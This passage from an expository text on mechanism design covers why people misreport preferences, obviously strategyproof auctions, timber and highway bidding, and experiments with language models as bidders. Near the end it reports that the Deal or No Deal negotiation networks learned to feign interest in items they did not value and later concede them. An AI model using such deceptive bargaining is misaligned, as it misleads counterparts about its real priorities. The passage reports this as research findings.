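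*The Mechanism Is Truthful, Why Aren't You?* (Hassidim, Marciano and colleagues, 2017) reviewed evidence from several countries and found that misreporting is more common among people with lower cognitive ability and among those who expect stronger competition. *The Limits of Incentives in Economic Matching Procedures* (Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, 2021) studied the Israeli psychology match and also found that misreporting was associated with weaker applicants. These applicants may believe that an ambitious first choice will waste a chance, which is true in some other admissions systems. Many of these errors could do them little harm, because a student with almost no chance of a scholarship loses almost nothing by ranking it too low. But the errors bias the data, so a planner who averages reported preferences would misjudge weaker applicants in particular.

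*Too smart for their own good* (Rosenfeld and Hassidim, 2020) reports that Israel's market for medical internships replaced a truthful mechanism with a more efficient, "almost" truthful one. If many participants misreport even when they have no reason to, a designer may doubt the value of exact truthfulness, but the new mechanism gives some participants a reason to lie.

### Making honesty easy to see

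Shengwu Li proposed in 2017 that people misreport because they cannot see why honesty is safe. A mechanism is *obviously strategyproof* if, at any point where an agent might abandon the honest strategy, the worst possible outcome of staying honest is at least as good as the best possible outcome of deviating.

A sealed second-price auction fails this test. Suppose a bidder values an item at 30. The worst result of bidding 30 is to lose and get nothing. The best result of bidding 35 is to win the item at a price near zero, for a profit of almost 30. To see that 35 is no better, the bidder has to compare the two bids for each possible set of rival bids.

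An ascending clock auction has the same winner and price but passes the test. The price rises, and each bidder decides only whether to stay or leave. For a bidder who values the item at 30, leaving at a price of 20 gives nothing, and staying until 30 can't do worse. At 31, leaving still gives nothing, and staying can't do better, because the bidder would either lose and get nothing or win at a loss. The bidder therefore never has to think about what rivals might do.

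Li tested the idea in the laboratory, partly with a procedure in which four players take prizes in a random order. When players submitted rankings in advance, 36% of games ended differently than they would have with honest play. When players took turns choosing from the remaining prizes, only 7% did. Players had no more reason to lie when ranking than when choosing directly, so the format must explain the difference.

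Shah and colleagues put the published auction results on a common scale. Bids in the sealed version of one auction missed the bidder's value by an average of 9.3% of the mean value, compared with 5.8% with a clock that hid when rivals left and 3.5% with a clock that showed it. These numbers are reconstructed from published summaries because the individual bids were not generally available. The clock that showed exits produced smaller errors than the sealed version in every reconstruction, and the clock that hid them did so in about 93%.

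Li's definition probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, because part of it comes from how a mechanism is explained. Yves Breitmoser and Sebastian Schweighofer-Kodritsch found that people also bid more truthfully in a sealed auction if the instructions describe the bid as the price at which they would drop out of a rising-clock auction, even though the sealed auction still fails Li's test.

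The remedy isn't always available. Deferred acceptance has an obviously strategyproof version only when the programmes' priorities over applicants fit a restrictive pattern. The median vote that gave P, Q and Y the bus isn't obviously strategyproof either. P could honestly name the taxi and still get the train, worth −17.5 to P, or name the train and get the taxi, worth −10, if both others named the taxi. Asking the three in turn doesn't solve this for whoever answers first. A planner who can't charge money may therefore find a rule that is truthful in theory but under which participants can't easily see that honesty is safe.

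### Timber bids spread across species

When bidders submit a separate number for each part of what is being sold, those numbers may not reveal how they value each part. Susan Athey and Jonathan Levin examined such bids in *Information and Competition in U.S. Forest Service Timber Auctions* (2001), using sales from 1976 to 1990. The Forest Service estimates how much timber of each species stands on a tract, and firms bid a price per unit for each species. The Forest Service multiplies these prices by its estimates to find the highest total, but the winner pays for the timber it actually cuts.

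A firm with better information can exploit the difference. Suppose the official estimate is 50 units of fir and 50 of pine, but a firm has inspected the tract and expects 60 of fir and 40 of pine.

| Price for fir | Price for pine | Total used to pick the winner | Payment if the firm is right | Payment if it is really 40 fir and 60 pine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
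| 50 | 150 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 11,000 |
| 0 | 200 | 10,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 |

All three bids are equally likely to win, but the firm pays less if it puts more of its bid on pine, which the Forest Service has overestimated. Athey and Levin had both the estimates and the volumes that loggers later cut. They found that firms did skew their bids in the profitable direction, so the firms knew something about the tracts that the Forest Service didn't. Athey and Levin also concluded that competition limits how much firms earn from this knowledge, because rivals with similar information bid up the total.

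The bid of 50 and 150 is skewed because the firm's estimate differs from the official one, so it is not evidence that pine is worth three times as much as fir to the firm. The firm would bid the same way whatever its relative profit on the two species, as long as the total stayed the same.

The size of the skew gives some information about a firm's utility. A firm that cared only about average profit and trusted its own estimate would make the extreme bid in the last row, and a firm that disliked risk would skew its bid less. But a firm might also skew its bid less because it was unsure of its estimate or feared that the Forest Service would reject a lopsided bid. Valentin Bolotnyy and Shoshana Vasserman later estimated contractors' risk aversion from similar bids for bridge maintenance in Massachusetts. Their estimate describes how a firm's utility curves in money but doesn't provide weights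 on several objectives.

### Highway contracts scored on price and days

California's highway contracts came closer to commuters' preferred trade-off between cost and time when contractors bid on both. In *Procurement Contracting with Time Incentives* (2011), Gregory Lewis and Patrick Bajari studied projects that the state's transport department awarded between 2003 and 2008. For some of them, each contractor bid a price and a number of days. The department added the price to the number of days multiplied by a daily cost to road users, and chose the bid with the lowest total. These projects finished 30 to 40% faster than similar ones awarded on price alone, and Lewis and Bajari estimate that the benefit to commuters exceeded the extra construction cost.

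We can infer something about contractors' private costs from their bids. Suppose each day adds $10,000 to the total and a contractor offers 100 days. If finishing a day sooner would have cost it $8,000, it could have offered 99 days and raised its price by $9,000, improving both its profit and its chance of winning. So the hundredth day must save the contractor at least about $10,000. As with a single choice from a straight-line option set, this gives the rate of exchange at only one point on the cost curve.

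The number of days a contractor promises is informative only if breaking the promise is expensive. Suppose the penalty for lateness is $6,000 a day. A contractor who intends to take 100 days can promise 90, raise its price by $100,000 without changing its total score, and pay $60,000 in penalties. It makes an extra $40,000 from the false promise. A penalty of $10,000 a day removes this gain. Researchers can also compare promises with completion dates, but they can't check someone's stated preference weights this way.

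Even perfect data of this kind would show only what it costs a contractor to work faster. Commuters don't bid, and the department decides how much weight to give their delays, as in the maintenance tenders that Scharpff and colleagues studied. The estimated benefit therefore depends on an assumption about the value of commuters' time that the bids can't confirm.

### Language models as bidders

People increasingly let programs based on language models act for them, so a mechanism may need truthful reports from models as well as from people. A model might misreport because lying gets a better outcome, or because it fails to identify honesty as the best strategy. Auction experiments test for the second problem.

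Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B in auctions and matching tests. In the auctions, three bidders each received a random value between $0 and $49. In the matching tests, four students ranked four schools under deferred acceptance, and the researchers counted the pairs of schools each model put in the wrong order. They aimed to repeat each matching test 50 times.

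| Model | Average bid minus value, sealed | Average bid minus value, clock | Wrongly ordered pairs | Wrongly ordered pairs, with payoff tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.5 | −$0.1 | 5.8% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.6 | −$1.2 | 7.6% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4o | −$3.3 | −$0.5 | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.3 | −$0.3 | 2.6% | 1.4% |

All four models bid too little on average in sealed-bid auctions, whereas people usually bid too much. This may be because the most common plan the models wrote was to bid just below value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense when winners pay their own bid but not when they pay the second-highest bid. A clock auction reduced the error for every model.

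The *payoff tree* in the last column is a short text that explains what happens if the agent's bid or application succeeds or fails. It roughly halved the average error in both settings. A simpler message worked better in matching. Telling models that a rejection only redirects an application, and never eliminates it, cut the share of pairs they ordered wrongly from 4.2% to 0.2%.

The effect of replacing the ranking with yes-or-no questions about one school at a time was less clear. Gemini and GPT-4o made no errors, Gemma made 3 in 210 answers and Claude made 16 in 194. A wrong answer to one question isn't comparable with a wrong pair in a ranking, so these figures don't show whether the questions made the models more truthful.

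Zhu and colleagues found that models did worse overall when asked to think about what their opponents believed or to plan through the rounds of the matching procedure. Prompting models to consider opponents' likely bids raised the average size of the bidding error from $3.16 to $3.93. Honesty is the best strategy in these mechanisms whatever opponents do, so thinking about opponents could only distract the models.

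A model's written plan was also a poor guide to whether it understood why the rules made honest bidding safe. One message told bidders that their bid determines whether they win, not what they pay. It reduced the average error from $3.20 to $1.95, yet none of the 600 plans written after reading it repeated the point. Another prompt, which asked for the worst case of each bid, raised the share of plans that discussed worst cases from 2% to 43% but left bids almost unchanged. The plans did predict the bids. When a plan named an amount, the model nearly always bid that amount.

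The evidence for the two most helpful auction messages is weaker than these averages suggest. Each effect is statistically significant on its own, but after correction for all twenty messages the researchers tried, both fall just short of the usual threshold. Neither is significant in a stricter test that treats only the four models as independent cases.

These results also come from old models. Zhu and colleagues chose models that still made enough errors to study, and note that more capable models are already close to truthful. Shah and colleagues found the same with GPT-5-mini, a small reasoning model from August 2025. In a sealed second-price auction, its bids missed its true value by only 0.2% of the average value, compared with 8.7% for GPT-4o, about 5.6% for people, and 55% for Llama-3-8B, a much weaker model. In clock auctions, GPT-5-mini stated the best strategy but never completed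 the round-by-round procedure.

Designers might use simulated bidders to predict how people will respond to a new mechanism. Shah and colleagues compared five language models with human results across seven auction formats. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash reproduced several orderings that matter to a designer. For example, they made fewer errors in clock auctions than in sealed-bid auctions wherever there were enough data. But they didn't reproduce the size of human errors and often got the direction wrong. In second-price auctions with independent values, about 92% of people's untruthful bids were too high, while 81% of GPT-4o's inaccurate bids were too low. GPT-5-mini was no use for predicting people's responses because it made hardly any errors to compare with theirs.

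In all of these experiments, the researchers gave each model its true value or the values that determined its ranking. Bidders had to report one number and maximise profit. The experiments test whether a model can recognise a dominant strategy, but not whether it would honestly report how it, or the person it acts for, weighs cost against time.

### Hidden priorities in bargaining between programs

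In the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, which has run since 2010, programs exchange offers on several issues without knowing each other's preferences. Many of them estimate how much weight an opponent puts on each issue from how its offers change. They usually assume that a negotiator gives way first on what matters least to it, so they assign a high weight to an issue on which its demands hardly change.

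In the fruit example, this method would expose a careless liar. A woman who says she likes all fruit equally but asks for three apples in every offer reveals that she wants apples. To support her story, she would sometimes have to ask for oranges instead, and the man might accept. False offers are therefore riskier than false statements. But she can still distort the estimate by insisting for a while on something she doesn't value and then giving it up in return for a concession.

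Programs have learned to feign interest in items without being told to. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Mike Lewis and colleagues trained small neural networks to negotiate in English over how to divide books, hats and balls. Each side had private values for the items. After practice against another copy, the networks sometimes showed interest in an item worth nothing to them and later "conceded" it as a compromise, the tactic that O'Connor and Carnevale's participants used. Lewis and colleagues gave examples but did not report how often this happened. The networks were also far smaller than current language models, and their training rewarded only the points they won, so the finding doesn't tell us how often a present-day assistant would do the same.

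*A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (Benac, Ma and colleagues, 2026) has almost the right structure for a larger test. Some of its games come from position papers written for a climate negotiation exercise. In each game, several parties make binding commitments one deal at a time. These commitments determine how far the group achieves each of several goals, and each party's payoff is a weighted sum of these achievements. The list of achievements is a shared return vector, and the parties differ in their weights, which may be negative.

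In the version that Benac and colleagues tested, every party knew everyone else's true weights, so nobody could gain by misstating them and nobody had to infer them. The bargaining programs were planners and reinforcement learners, not language models, and none of them did best in all kinds of game. Benac and colleagues point out that their generator can also hide each party's utilities, so that the others have to estimate them during the negotiation. A party that wanted to disguise its weights would then have to make irreversible commitments consistent with the false ones.
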